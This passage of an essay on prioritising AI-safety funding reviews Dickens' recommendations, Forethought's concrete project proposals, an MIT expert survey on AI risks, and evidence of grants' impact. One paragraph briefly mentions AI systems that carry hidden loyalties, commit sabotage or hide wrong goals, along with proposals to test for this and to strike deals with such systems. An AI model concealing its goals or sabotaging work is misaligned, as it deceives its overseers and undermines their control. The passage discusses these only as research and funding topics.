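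They compare the alternatives qualitatively. They think work on tools has more leverage than direct technical research because it could steer far more AI labour in the future. They also think many people can work on tools at once, whereas people in politics have to compete for a few positions of influence.

Michael Dickens reached almost the opposite conclusion about politics in a review that Rethink Priorities commissioned. He favours advocacy because so few people do it, and cites an estimate that AI policy has about three researchers for every advocate. Two of his four main recommendations are talking to policymakers about existential risk and writing legislation. The other two are training AI systems to treat animals better and planning for animal welfare after AI transforms society.

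Dickens is unusually open about where he relied on judgement. He spent three months on the review and narrowed it to two areas before listing any projects, partly because he thought he was more likely to find good projects in them. He set aside AI-enabled coups, which 80,000 Hours had just put near the top of its list, because he saw no way to solve the problem in time.

His case for the work on animals supposes that AI aligned with human values has a 20 per cent chance of being bad for animals, and he points out that the subject gets much less than 20 per cent of AI safety funding. He calls this an extremely basic case. It leaves out a step that allocation arguments can easily skip, which is to estimate what more money would achieve. If nobody could reduce the risk, the right share would be zero, and if a cheap change to training would remove it, a small grant might be enough.

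He also considers whether advocacy could backfire. He found in earlier research that peaceful protests increased public support, so he expects milder forms of advocacy to be fairly safe, though he has no direct evidence. He worries most that some people he respects think advocacy backfires by default, for reasons he doesn't understand. Given the unilateralist's curse, a funder should probably learn those reasons before paying for a campaign.

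### From arguments to projects

Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* proposes eight projects that could start now, listed roughly in order of its authors' enthusiasm. Two of them, tools for sound reasoning across society and tools for coordination, overlap with much of *AI Tools for Existential Security*. One suggestion is a confidential monitor for arms control, which is similar to the verification programme.

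The first project Forethought suggests is an independent organisation to test AI systems' character, such as their honesty and willingness to refuse dangerous requests, and check it against the developers' published rules. Other projects would test AI systems for sabotage and hidden loyalties, or create a think tank on space law. Forethought also suggests a broker that could make credible deals with AI systems that have the wrong goals. The deals would reward these systems for admitting it and for helping with safety research before more dangerous successors arrive.

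Forethought's argument for the second project is that AI able to do macrostrategy, the big-picture research that includes opportunity modelling, would be very useful even if it came only three to six months earlier. Good judgement in macrostrategy is hard to train because there are few good examples and no answer key. Forethought therefore suggests collecting expert ratings of arguments, and thinks training would need dozens of times more ratings than an existing collection contains. It also suggests reserving computing power in advance and being ready to spend far more than $100 million on running the models.

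The case for forming a coalition of machine-learning researchers soon is that staff at AI companies have influence now because they are hard to replace, and will lose most of it once AI can do their jobs. If they agreed in advance on minimal conditions for their work, they could jointly refuse to work if a company or government broke those conditions. The next steps are to write a fuller plan, study existing unions and recruit a few founding members. Forethought warns that the coalition could backfire or drift from its purpose.

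These proposals are specific enough to start work on, but funders can't yet compare them because Forethought gives few costs and no probabilities of success. Nobody could tell from the list whether the coalition should get ten times as much money as the space institute or a tenth as much. Forethought is already working on AI character and space, and others on its staff disagree about which projects should rank highest.

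Forethought is much less confident that space is an important subject now, because space may matter only late in a period of very rapid AI progress. It has sensibly started with a six-month fellowship for three full-time scholars, partly to settle this question. In the terms of the earlier models, it is gathering information before making the larger commitment.

### Ranking dangers instead of remedies

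A funder might hope to avoid such detailed work by asking experts which risks matter most. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports the views of 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk. It used the Delphi method, in which people normally answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The five risks with the most severe expected harm over the next five years were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information.

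The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations continue as they are. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, 100 billion dollars in damage, or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. Most such events would leave humanity's long-term prospects largely intact, so the percentages can't replace an estimate of existential risk.

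Respondents were also asked what would happen if governments and organisations made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. They still gave five risks more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. These five included environmental harm and inequality, which were not among the five most severe risks, and left out competitive dynamics, which was. The ranking of risks can therefore change once people take efforts to reduce them into account.

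Even this second set of answers doesn't rank remedies. The answers cover all the efforts against a risk as one package, and they don't include the package's cost or how much one more grant would add. Money may still be better spent on the smaller danger, as in the earlier example of threats A and B.

The survey is more useful for finding who should act. The experts thought users and the public were the most vulnerable, and developers, governments and regulators the most responsible. This suggests that a project's causal chain has to lead to the responsible groups. A project that only warns the public, for example, also needs a way for public concern to change what developers or governments do.

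### Has any of this improved decisions?

While raising money, Forethought said that its research had contributed to AI companies' plans, influenced 80,000 Hours' list of problems and helped bring about a venture capital fund focused on safety. 80,000 Hours confirms part of this by naming Forethought and Coefficient Giving among the sources it uses to assess problems. That is good evidence of influence, but it doesn't show that the new list is better than the old one.

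It also means the organisations' agreement is weak evidence that they are right. If Forethought makes a mistake about power grabs and 80,000 Hours relies on that work, both will be wrong in the same way.

Coefficient Giving can point to developments that followed its grants. In 2019, for example, it gave $250,000 to a student project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first group had five fellows. MATS now runs several groups a year, each with about 100 fellows, and reports that over 80 per cent of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security.

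This growth is impressive, but the record counts people and jobs. Some of the fellows would have entered the field anyway. If half of the 80 per cent now working in it would have done so without MATS, the programme brought only 40 per cent of its fellows into the field. A funder would then have to estimate how much their work lowers the risk, which nobody has measured.

Researchers can measure some health outcomes directly, but they have no equivalent measure for existential risk. After a 2019 study found high levels of lead in turmeric in Bangladesh, the authorities acted, and a later study found that people's blood lead levels had fallen by about 30 per cent. Researchers could measure the fall even if they disagreed about how much of it was due to the action.

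Berger says that some of Coefficient's largest regrets are not investing sooner in neglected areas such as lead poisoning, which had looked promising from the first investigations. Coefficient did fund work to build up biosecurity before Covid-19, but he describes the global response to the pandemic as deeply inadequate and says that most of the necessary reforms still haven't happened. Nobody knows how the world would have done without those grants.

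Berger also says that a good theoretical paper on using AI for safety work is still far from a funding plan. Coefficient lost several of its most experienced AI strategy researchers in 2025 and may rebuild the team to help turn such analysis into grants.

A funder could better test its judgements by following the projects that just met its standard and those that just missed it, to see whether the first group achieved more. It could also record a probability for each early step when it makes a grant. If 100 grants each had a 30 per cent chance of producing a tool that a government adopted, about 30 should succeed. If only ten did, chance would be a poor explanation unless the failures shared a cause, and the funder would have reason to lower its next estimates.
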